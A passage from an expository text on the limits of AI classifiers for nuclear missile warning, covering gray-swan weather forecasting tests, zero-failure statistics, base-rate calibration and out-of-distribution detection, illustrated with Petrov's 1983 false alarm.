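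Importance sampling makes rare events common in a simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose a component fails on one simulated night in a million. An engineer can make the failure 10,000 times as common, so it occurs on one night in 100, and count each failure as a ten-thousandth of one. A short run then gives examples of the failure and an estimate of its true frequency in the model.

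Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a related method for heat waves over France and the US Midwest. They started 400 parallel runs of a physics-based climate model. At intervals, a fast AI model forecast which runs were heading for extreme heat, and the method copied those runs, stopped less promising ones and kept track of the statistical weights. Its estimates were accurate even for heat waves that occur once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs gave accurate estimates only for those that occur at least once every 50 years or so. For the rarest events, the method needed roughly a hundredth of the computation. When the AI model simulated heat waves by itself, it was inaccurate even for events expected about once a decade.

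Lancelin and colleagues note that they did not examine how faithfully the climate model's rare events represent the real world. The same caveat would apply to a simulated warning network, though the method could still find unlikely combinations of sunlight, cloud and faulty hardware that look like an attack. The frequency of first strikes, however, depends on what governments decide, and no one has equations for those decisions comparable to the equations for air and heat.

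### Removing the strongest storms

None of these substitutes includes the event itself, so a program would have to generalize from milder or merely similar cases. Weather researchers can test this kind of generalization directly by deleting known extremes from the training data and then checking the forecasts against what happened. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They use "gray swan" to mean a weather event that is physically possible but stronger and rarer than anything in the training data.

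The researchers trained FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further, on global weather data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. A second left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm). This removed 25% of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. A third version, the control, left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. The last two left out strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained each version five times, for 25 models in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

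The models trained on all the data forecast strong cyclones fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength, and the control models did about as well. Forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones barely went below 980 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full and control models reached Category 5 pressure, while every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa for five days. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

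Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. A later section covers methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs. The usual measures of forecasting skill didn't reveal the problem either, because the models trained without strong cyclones were about as good as the others at forecasting everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones. A warning program could likewise have an excellent record on ordinary nights and still fail in an attack.

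Examples of strong cyclones from another ocean helped. Models whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one region correctly forecast that every tested storm there would intensify, and many of the forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although the training data contained many with equally low pressure. Those storms draw their energy from a different process, and their winds relate to their pressure differently.

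A rocket burns in much the same way whoever fires it, so for recognizing launches, a conventional missile war is like a cyclone in another ocean. For judging the purpose of an attack, it may be more like a storm outside the tropics, which gives a similar reading on one instrument but has a different cause.

FourCastNet predicted that unprecedented storms would resemble the ones in its training data. A warning program trained on tests and small salvos might similarly underestimate a massive strike. It would probably classify Petrov's alert correctly as false, but its answer would have little to do with his reason for doubting the alert.

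### Later work on record-breaking weather

Forecasts of a storm around Dubai in April 2024 are consistent with the cyclone experiment, though they at first seem to contradict it. The storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, against a maximum of 33 mm for that area in the training data, yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that the training data included similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more. They then briefly retrained GraphCast on data in which they capped the rainfall of those storms at 30 mm and left Dubai's own history unchanged. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, while its global accuracy barely changed. The earlier success had therefore depended on learning from storms in other regions, and Sun and colleagues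 found no evidence that the model could extrapolate from weaker storms.

A few extreme examples may not be enough, either. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm for five storms that produced 90 to 100 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. This may be partly because such models smooth out small, intense features, which more examples alone might not fix.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested a much larger set of events, including 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records from 2020 alone, counting each place and time separately. Most of the AI models beat the leading physics-based model on average weather, but the physics-based model was better on records at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin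 by which an event broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the maximum in their training data. The AI models also predicted too few records and tended to fail on the same events, possibly because they shared training data. Warning programs trained on the same simulated attacks might therefore agree without providing independent confirmation.

Newer models have improved on part of this. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. The best, FGN, predicted cyclone positions better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it still underestimated peak winds. Another model, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, was trained on a worldwide database of past cyclones as well as general weather data. For storms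 from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of both position and strength were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more closer to the event.

These results rule out a general claim that AI cannot predict extremes. But FGN and the cyclone model both had real cyclones in their training data, so the results don't show that a model can manage without examples. Warning systems have no comparable data on nuclear attacks. Weather is also probably the easier case, because the same physical laws govern weak and strong storms and forecasters don't face an adversary trying to deceive them.

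### How long a clean record would have to be

Testing runs into the same shortage of events. Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a record with no failures: if a system has run for *n* nights without a false alert, its rate of false alerts is probably below 3/*n* per night. The rule follows from the chance of a clean run. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean nights is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

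This chance falls to about 5% when *np* reaches 3. If the rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run this long would occur less than 5% of the time, which is why statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% confidence limit.

Showing that a system gives fewer than one false alert in 100,000 nights takes about 300,000 nights without a false alert, or about 820 years. If one false alert occurs, it takes about 470,000 nights, or 1,300 years. Oko had been in service for only about 270 nights when Petrov's alarm went off. Even a perfect record until then would have shown only that the false-alert rate was probably below 1 in 90 nights.

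The calculation assumes that nights are independent and the system does not change, so strictly speaking a major software update restarts the count. Running hundreds of copies at once would not save time, because the same unusual cloud could trigger a false alert in all of them. Replaying old sensor data helps somewhat. Forty years of archived nights without a false alert would lower the limit to about 1 in 4,900, provided the engineers had not trained the system on those nights.

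The rule gives no limit on the rate of misses, because that limit depends on the number of real attacks, which is zero. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, describe the same difficulty in nuclear reactors, where an intruder might feed false sensor readings to the operators. They trained a detector only on normal data from Purdue University's reactor. It identified false readings with more than 93% accuracy and raised false alarms less than 1% of the time. But they studied only one kind of attack, in which the intruder replays recorded signals, and they note that the lack of real cases makes it impossible to test how often such methods miss an attack. Similarly, a warning program that detects all of 3,000 simulated strikes probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 strikes of the kind its designers imagined, but the test doesn't show how often it would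 miss other kinds.

### What stress tests can show

A stress test deliberately creates difficult conditions, and one wrong answer is enough to prove that a program has a fault. Engineers could replay the sunlit clouds of 1983, the training tape of 1979 and the random twos of 1980 to see whether the program mistakes any of them for an attack. They could also change only the number of missiles in an alert, from five to 500, and measure how much the program's estimated probability of an attack changes. If the estimate stays the same, the program is not using Petrov's argument, even if it classifies the alert correctly.

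Engineers can also search for failures that nobody has recorded. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to simulate Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to the starting conditions until the simulated storm became like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, and the method produced similar results from four other hurricanes. The same kind of search could start with data from a harmless night and look for the smallest realistic change that makes a warning program report an attack.

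Stress tests can also replace centuries of waiting when the cause of a false alarm is known. Suppose that sun, clouds and satellite line up in a way that can trigger a false alert on one night in 300, and that a program gives no false alerts in 3,000 realistic simulations of such nights. By the rule of three, it probably gives a false alert on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, so this cause would produce fewer than one false alert in 300,000 nights overall. Showing this by observing real nights would take about 2,500 years. The result does not cover causes that the engineers left out of the simulations.

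Designers could repeat the cyclone deletion experiment with simulated attacks. They could remove every small strike on the leadership from the training data, retrain the program and test it on those strikes. If the program dismissed them, its ability to recognize such attacks would depend on someone having imagined them beforehand. The test could not show how likely an enemy is to try such a strike.

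## Calibrating probabilities for events that almost never happen

A program trained on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks estimates probabilities as if half of all cases were attacks. Attacks almost never happen in actual use, so those probabilities will be far too high. Engineers can correct them with a single multiplication, which builds in the low prior that Petrov brought to the alert. The result depends on the base rate they supply and on the program's original scores, and both are hard to check for an event that has never occurred.

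### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it rates at 10% happen about one time in ten. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) distinguishes this from average calibration, which requires only that the mean predicted probability equal the overall event rate. A model can be calibrated on average while overestimating the probability for half its cases and underestimating it for the rest.

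The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, computes it by sorting cases into ten bins by stated probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), finding the gap in each bin between the mean stated probability and the actual frequency, and averaging the gaps in proportion to the number of cases:

error = sum over bins of (share of cases in bin) × |actual frequency − mean stated probability|

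Because of that weighting, a bin with few cases hardly counts. Suppose the bank's fraud filter rates a million purchases, of which 100 are fraudulent:

| Stated probability of fraud | Purchases | Frauds expected | Actual frauds | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.009% | 989,900 | 89 | 89 | 0.009% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 1 | 1% |

The filter's probabilities are 1,000 times too low in the first row and 90 times too high in the last, yet its expected calibration error is only about 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point. A filter that gave every purchase a probability of zero would have the same error.

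A model can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. For example, it could ignore its inputs and always give the event's overall frequency (Adler, Chang and colleagues, *Beyond Accuracy*, 2025).

### The correction for a different base rate

A classifier's probability combines the evidence in the input with the base rate in the training data. If the input carries no information, the output is the training base rate (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025, *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*). A classifier trained on data in which half the examples are attacks would therefore assign a 50% probability of attack to a blank screen.

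By Bayes' rule, a well-trained model's odds equal the odds of the event in the training data times the likelihood ratio. The right odds in use are the odds of the event in use times the same likelihood ratio. To get from one to the other, engineers divide out the old odds and multiply by the new:

deployed odds = model odds × (odds of the event in use ÷ odds of the event in the training data)

Suppose engineers train a program on equal numbers of attack nights and ordinary nights, and one night it outputs a 0.99 probability of attack, or odds of 99 to 1. If attacks occur on 1 night in 100,000 where the program is used, the base-rate odds are 1 to 99,999. Because the training odds were 1 to 1, multiplying the program's odds by the base-rate odds gives the corrected odds of 99 to 99,999, or a probability of about 0.1%. The program would have to output about 0.99999 for the corrected probability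 to reach 50%.

| Model's stated probability | Corrected, base rate 1 in 100,000 | Corrected, base rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.99999 | 50% | 99% |

Adjusting a classifier's output for the true base rate applies base-rate skepticism through arithmetic, without retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker already described the formula as well known in 2002, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. The adjustment never changes which of two alerts ranks as more dangerous, so its effect on a yes-or-no decision is the same as raising the threshold, here from 0.5 to 0.99999.

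### Which base rate to use

The right base rate depends on which non-attack examples the model was trained on. In the last section's hypothetical, a model trained on 1,000 simulated attacks and 1,000 false alarms gave a small alert about a 2% chance of being an attack. Its training data included no nights without alerts, so the correction should use the share of *alerts* that are attacks, which was about 0.9% in the earlier calm example. The corrected probability is 1 in 5,300, the same as in the calculation of Petrov's reasoning.

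Using the share of nights with an attack as the base rate would be a serious mistake, because it ignores the fact that an alert has already occurred. If a program trained on attacks and false alarms outputs a probability of 0.99, adjusting for the correct base rate, the 0.9% of alerts that are attacks, gives a probability of about 48%. Using the share of nights, 1 in 100,000, gives 0.1%.

After correction for the base rate, a score of 0.99 becomes a 1% probability of attack if attacks occur on 1 night in 10,000, and 0.01% if they occur on 1 in a million. Nobody has measured either rate, and any error in the base rate changes the probability by about the same factor. A fixed rate would also be wrong in a crisis, when the program matters most. Whoever sets the rate and decides when to change it is therefore, in effect, deciding how skeptical the program is of alerts.

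With a low enough base rate, the program would dismiss every alert. If the rate is zero, no evidence can raise the probability of an attack. At 1 in 100,000, a program whose scores never exceed 0.999 can never report more than a 1% chance, even during a real attack. The program could still be useful, since 1% is well above the 0.1% threshold for starting bomber engines in the earlier example. But a government that waited for a 50% chance would never receive a warning.

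### When attacks look different from the training data

The formula adjusts only for how common attacks are. Saerens and colleagues assume that the cases within each class look the same in training and in use. If simulated attacks are unlike real ones, the likelihood ratio is wrong, and no choice of base rate will reliably correct it.

Training examples of events and non-events can differ for reasons unrelated to the event. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a study that compares liver cancer patients from a hospital with people from the general population. The patients have cancer, but they have also sought care and found the right specialist. A warning program faces a similar problem if its training examples of attacks come from a simulator and its examples of false alarms come from real sensors. It might learn to recognize simulated data, and then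 give a low score to a real attack recorded by real sensors.

Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, trained classifiers on 4.9 million crash records from four US states to identify crashes involving animals, which made up 3.75% to 13.96% of the records. Within a state, the classifiers could estimate the share of such crashes to within 0.1 percentage points. A model applied to another state still ranked records well, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated, perhaps partly because two states counted domestic animals and two did not. A warning program moved to a new satellite could likewise still rank alerts well but give wrong probabilities.

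### Scores close to 1

If attacks occur in 1 of every 100,000 cases, a score of 0.999 from a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks corresponds to about a 1% chance of attack, and a score of 0.99999 corresponds to a 50% chance. Few training sets can support that distinction. If one in a thousand of the training examples that look most like attacks is mislabeled "no attack", the best-fitting score for such inputs is 0.999, however clear the evidence.

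Computer arithmetic can also limit the scores. In the 16-bit format that some neural networks use to save memory, the largest number below 1 is about 0.9995, which corresponds to a corrected probability of 2%. The next possible score is exactly 1, which means infinite odds. Correcting for any base rate above zero leaves those odds infinite, so the corrected probability would jump from 2% to 100%. Engineers can avoid this by storing the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, but the extra digits are useful only if they are accurate. By the rule of three, checking their accuracy would again take centuries of ordinary nights.

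### What rebalancing does to probabilities

Adding simulated attacks is one way of rebalancing data, a common practice when one class is rare. Engineers can also copy the rare cases (oversampling), discard most of the common ones (undersampling), or use SMOTE, which creates new rare cases by interpolating between real ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 experimental studies of SMOTE and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

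Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, measured the effect of rebalancing training data on ten medical prediction tasks covering 605,842 patients. They trained separate versions of each model on the original data and on data rebalanced to equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, then tested them all on patients with the original mix. Rebalancing did not improve the models' ranking of patients by risk, apart from a slight gain on one task, and it generally made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

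The prior-shift formula often predicts the size of the error. In the coronary artery disease data, 11.1% of patients had the disease, so training on equal numbers should make the odds about eight times too high. Andersen and colleagues report calibration intercepts, which measure the average error in the logarithm of the odds, and these imply almost exactly that factor for all three rebalancing methods. In the sepsis data, the predicted event was survival, which occurred in 92.6% of cases, and rebalancing made its odds about 12.5 times too low, as the formula also predicts. If attacks occurred on 1 night in 100,000, rebalancing would make the odds of an attack about 100,000 times too high.

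The formula does not always match the observed error. In the data on undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, it predicts odds 24 times too high. For one type of model, oversampling and undersampling made the odds about 26 and 31 times too high, but SMOTE made them only about six times too high. Dividing the SMOTE model's odds by 24 would have reduced them to about a quarter of the correct value. On two other tasks, the models trained on the original data were already badly calibrated, so rebalancing was not the only cause of the error.

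When Liu tested the formula on models trained with SMOTE, the average calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. The likely reason, which Liu presents as a hypothesis, is that SMOTE's interpolation changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are. Simulated attacks could have the same effect.

Undersampling harmed calibration the most in Liu's experiments. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. But a control model trained on an equally small balanced sample did just as badly, which suggests that the main problem was the small number of training examples, about 50. Missile warning, at 1 attack in 100,000 nights, is more than a thousand times more unbalanced than Liu's most unbalanced dataset.

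### Rescaling with Platt and temperature methods

Instead of using a formula, engineers can compare a model's scores with outcomes on data held back from training. Platt scaling, an early method, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

corrected log odds = *a* × score + *b*

Temperature scaling, a simpler method common for neural networks, divides the log odds by one number, *T*. With *T* = 2, a stated 99% becomes about 91%. This makes overconfident predictions less extreme, but it leaves 50% at 50%, so it cannot by itself correct for a change in base rate. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling left the average predictions for a set of photographs systematically different from the true mix of categories, even when the mix had not changed.

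Platt scaling can represent the base-rate correction exactly. If the score is the model's log odds, setting *a* = 1 and *b* = −11.5 adjusts a model trained on data that was half attacks to a base rate of 1 in 100,000. But learning that value of *b* requires held-back data that contains real attacks at their real frequency. If the data contains no attacks, the best fit is again a probability of zero for every input.

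Researchers disagree about how well recalibration corrects models trained on rebalanced data. In Liu's tests, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, which was lower than the error of models trained on the original data. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues in 2025, which *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* summarizes, recalibration could not always reverse the harm from rebalancing. Both results concern events common enough to appear in the held-back data.

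Fitting the scale on common cases and extending it to rare ones is risky. Suppose a model needs *T* = 1.5 but engineers leave it at 1. An output of 90% should be 81%, a modest error that a test might miss. An output of 99.999% should be about 99.95%, which lowers the probability of an attack after the base-rate correction from 50% to 2%.

### Regression for rare events

Political scientists met the same difficulty in predicting wars. King and Zeng built a dataset of pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War, with 303,814 observations, of which only 1,042 were at war. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to give the log odds of an event. Their method keeps every war and only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then subtracts a constant from the log odds:

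ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

Here τ is the true share of events and ȳ is their share in the sample. This is the prior-shift correction in logarithms, and if attacks make up half the sample and the base rate is 1 in 100,000, the constant is again 11.5. King and Zeng estimate that sampling this way can save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data. The correction works for wars because historians can count them to find τ.

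King and Zeng also showed that ordinary logistic regression makes rare events look even rarer than they are. The model sees so many non-events that it learns their full range, but the few events cover only part of theirs. In a simple case, the error in the log odds is roughly

(π − 0.5) / (*n* × π × (1 − π))

where *n* is the number of observations and π the average probability of the event. For rare events this is close to −0.5 divided by the number of events. With 1,042 wars the bias is negligible, with ten events the odds come out about 5% too low, and with one event about 40% too low. With none, the formula has no answer. The statistician Paul Allison made the same point more simply: 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, but 2,000 in 100,000 are not, according to Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*.

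Ignoring uncertainty in the model's weights can cause a larger error. King and Zeng recommend averaging the probability over all plausible values of the weights instead of using only the best estimate. Suppose the best estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the log odds have a standard deviation of about 2. The average is then about 1 in 13,500, because the higher values raise the average more than the lower values reduce it. A program that reports only its best estimate would give a probability about seven times too low.

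### Estimating the base rate from unlabeled data

In many uses, engineers can estimate the new base rate without labels. Saerens and colleagues start with the training base rate, correct every score on the new data, and average the corrected scores to get a better estimate. They repeat this with each new estimate until it stops changing. In one test, they trained a neural network on classes of equal size and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases. When the true rate was 20%, the method estimated 21.4%. When it was 10%, the lowest rate they tested, the method estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%.

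According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the method converges to the true rate only if the classifier is fully calibrated. In simulations for *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), distorted probabilities made the estimates worse, but they were still far better than uncorrected ones. These tests involved only categories that appeared in the new data.

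If no attack occurs, the method has only false alarms to learn from. In the earlier example, an alert is 950 times as likely on a night with an attack, and the system should give about ten false alarms in 10,000 peaceful nights. If it gives ten or fewer, the estimated attack rate shrinks to zero, and the program would then dismiss every later alert. If it happens to give 15, the estimate settles at about 1 attack in 1,900 nights, and the program would rate each of those false alarms as 33% likely to be real. The five extra false alarms have this effect because the method cannot distinguish them from attacks without labels.

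Igiraneza and colleagues developed a version that reports a range for the base rate instead of a single figure. A range would reflect the uncertainty better than an estimate of zero, but the method would still assume that false alarms keep the same pattern of scores, so a new sensor fault would look like a rise in attacks.

### Scoring forecasts in the tail

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score, a proper rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It barely penalizes errors about rare events. If the true chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 and a program states 1 in 1,000, the extra penalty averages about one millionth.

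The logarithmic score, also proper, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a program assigned to what happened. If an attack occurs, a program that stated 1 in 100,000 receives a penalty of 11.5, one that stated 1 in 10 million receives 16.1, and one that stated zero receives an infinite penalty. This discourages false certainty, but only if the test data include an attack. If they don't, both rules favor a program that always states zero.

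Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards anyone who always predicts disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) discusses rules that emphasize extremes but remain proper. One of them, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, evaluates forecasts of a quantity. It adds up Brier scores for whether the quantity will exceed each possible threshold, giving more weight to chosen thresholds. For a missile count, designers could give extra weight to thresholds above 100. The rule stays proper because they choose the weights before they know the outcome.

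Better scores do not guarantee good calibration in the tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduced a separate test of whether forecasts of extremes are reliable. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that a forecast can pass the standard checks but fail this test, and that training with a weighted score may not fix the problem. It suggests adding the error in the tail to the penalty during training. For missile warning, the extreme events used to measure that error would have to be simulated, so the program would become calibrated to the simulation.

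Calibration measurements of general-purpose forecasting models do not cover events this rare. Adler and colleagues tested five models on series such as product sales, crime reports and heart rates, and found them well calibrated on most. They also checked the highest and lowest tenths of the forecast range separately, and models that were already overconfident did worse there. They left the highest and lowest thousandths to future work.

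## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A program's probabilities are reliable only for inputs like the ones engineers used to calibrate it. The weather models trained without strong cyclones, for example, gave no sign that their forecasts of record storms were unreliable. Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike a model's training data, so that people can treat the model's answer with caution. Petrov's alarm would have warranted such a flag if, as Forden suspects, Oko had never operated under that alignment of sun, clouds and satellite. But a real nuclear attack would also be unlike anything on record, so he could not have determined from the flag alone whether the alert was false.

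### What a detector computes

Most detectors score how unfamiliar each input is and flag those above a threshold. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs go unflagged.

The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence. A neural network first computes a number for each category, called a logit, and then converts the logits *z* into probabilities with the softmax formula:

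p(category *c*) = e^(*z*_c) / (sum over all categories *k* of e^(*z*_k))

The maximum softmax score is the largest of these probabilities. A low value counts as unfamiliar, on the assumption that classifiers are less confident about strange inputs. The energy score uses the logits without converting them to probabilities:

energy = −ln(sum over all categories *k* of e^(*z*_k))

Here a high value counts as unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier has two categories, missile plume and sunlit cloud, and receives two inputs:

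| Input | Plume logit | Cloud logit | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 99.75% | −8.0 |
| B | 3 | −3 | 99.75% | −3.0 |

Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 6 in both cases, so the two inputs get the same score. Energy also depends on the size of the logits, and a threshold of −5 would flag input B.

Other detectors measure distance. They use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the logits to summarize the input. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's features *f* to a category's average *μ* is

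*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

where *C* is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula counts how many standard deviations the input is from the average on each feature, squares those numbers and adds them. Suppose plumes have an average speed of 30 with a standard deviation of 2, and an average brightness of 50 with a standard deviation of 5. A light with speed 40 and brightness 55 is five standard deviations away on one feature and one on the other, so *d*² is 25 + 1 = 26. If both features follow a bell curve, 99% of plumes have a *d*² below 9.2, so the detector would flag the light. A classifier that separates plumes from slow-moving clouds, however, might be even more confident about this light than about an ordinary plume, because it is even less like a cloud.

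The detector repeats the calculation for every category and keeps the smallest distance. A related method, *k*-nearest neighbors, measures the distance to the closest training examples instead of to category averages.

Generative models learn the distribution of the inputs without using categories. They then give each new input a density, a measure of how likely such an input is under the model. An input with low density is treated as unfamiliar.

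An ensemble is a group of classifiers that engineers train separately for the same task. They should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on strange ones:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty, from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for even odds between two categories. If one classifier gives a 99% chance of a plume and another gives 1%, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and the difference of 0.92 bits measures their disagreement. If the input is ambiguous and both classifiers give 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero.

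### Why unfamiliar does not mean false

A flag is evidence about an attack only if the detector flags real attacks and false alarms at different rates. Suppose it flags half of all false alarms because their causes are new. If it also flags nearly every real attack, because the simulated attacks in its training data were unrealistic, a flag doubles the odds that an alert is real. In the earlier calm example, the probability of an attack would rise from 0.9% to 1.9%. If the simulations were realistic and the detector flags only a tenth of real attacks, a flag divides the odds by five, and the probability falls to 0.2%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because no real attack has ever tested the simulations.

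Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the same point about density. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input *x* comes from some other source are proportional to

p(*x* if from another source) / p(*x* if from the training source)

A generative model of the training data provides only the denominator of this ratio, just as Petrov's remark about five missiles addressed only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio.

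Engineers could cover more of the ratio by running two detectors, one trained on known false alarms and one on modeled attacks. An alert that resembles past false alarms and is unlike the modeled attacks would deserve doubt. Petrov's alert was probably unlike both, because the reflection was new and the apparent attack was so small. Flags from both detectors would not have shown whether the alert was real. Petrov judged it false because he trusted his attack model enough to treat a departure from it as a sign of error. A detector has no basis for making that inference unless someone supplies one.

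### Odd readings and odd scenarios

The sensor layer of a warning system processes images of light and heat, so it has the data needed to flag an odd sensor reading, such as glare at an unusual angle. An assessment layer above it receives the number of missiles, their launch sites and perhaps the political situation, so it has the data needed to flag an odd scenario, such as an attack by five missiles.

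A detector in the sensor layer might have missed the glare in 1983 because the light resembled a rocket's plume. It would have had a better chance of catching it if its inputs had included the positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile fields, because their alignment was rare. But it would also have flagged a real launch during the same alignment.

If the sensor layer processed each light separately, it could not have flagged the number five as unusual, because each light would have looked like one ordinary plume. A detector in the assessment layer could have flagged it if its training data consisted mostly of large attacks. If the designers had chosen missile tests as the comparison instead, five would have been only slightly unusual.

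Past alarms differ in which layer contained something odd:

| Event | Sensor layer | Assessment layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training tape, November 1979 | Radars detected nothing | A large attack, familiar from exercises |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Sensors detected nothing | Odd: numbers jumped and differed between command posts |
| Sunlight, September 1983 | Odd alignment, but the light resembled a plume | Odd: five missiles, apparently from one base |
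| A real massive strike | Familiar plumes, but far more at once than in tests | Familiar from exercises, never observed |

The training tape is the most troubling case. A detector trained on exercises would probably not have flagged that alarm in either layer, since the sensors showed a normal empty sky and the massive attack on the tape looked like a normal exercise. The error was visible only in the mismatch between the two. But a real strike might well trigger a flag in the sensor layer because it would produce so many plumes.

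### Density models that prefer foreign images

Generative models can assign a higher probability density to unfamiliar inputs than to inputs like their training data, although researchers once widely expected them to be good at recognizing strange inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then measured the density it gave to photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap corresponds to a density about 2^3,300 times higher for the house numbers.

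A model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (1.833 bits) than to new clothing pictures (2.958 bits), where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Two other types of generative model gave the same result. However, the effect did not hold in both directions, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the pictures of animals and vehicles.

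Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to how much the images vary. House numbers vary less than the photographs and lie closer to the middle of the photographs' range, where the density is high. As a simpler example, suppose an input consists of 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest when every measurement is exactly 0, but real inputs are almost never close to that point, because the variation across all the measurements adds up to a squared distance from it of about 1,000. A broken sensor that reported the average value on every channel would therefore get the highest possible familiarity score.

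Better models do not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the features of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse. The Diffusion Transformer, a newer type of generative model, also failed to detect images unlike its training data.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

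Li and colleagues argue that the problem extends to almost every detector built on a classifier. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a softmax score measures whether the classifier is uncertain which category to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source, and nothing in a classifier's training rewards learning to tell the difference.

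In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from trucks do little to separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

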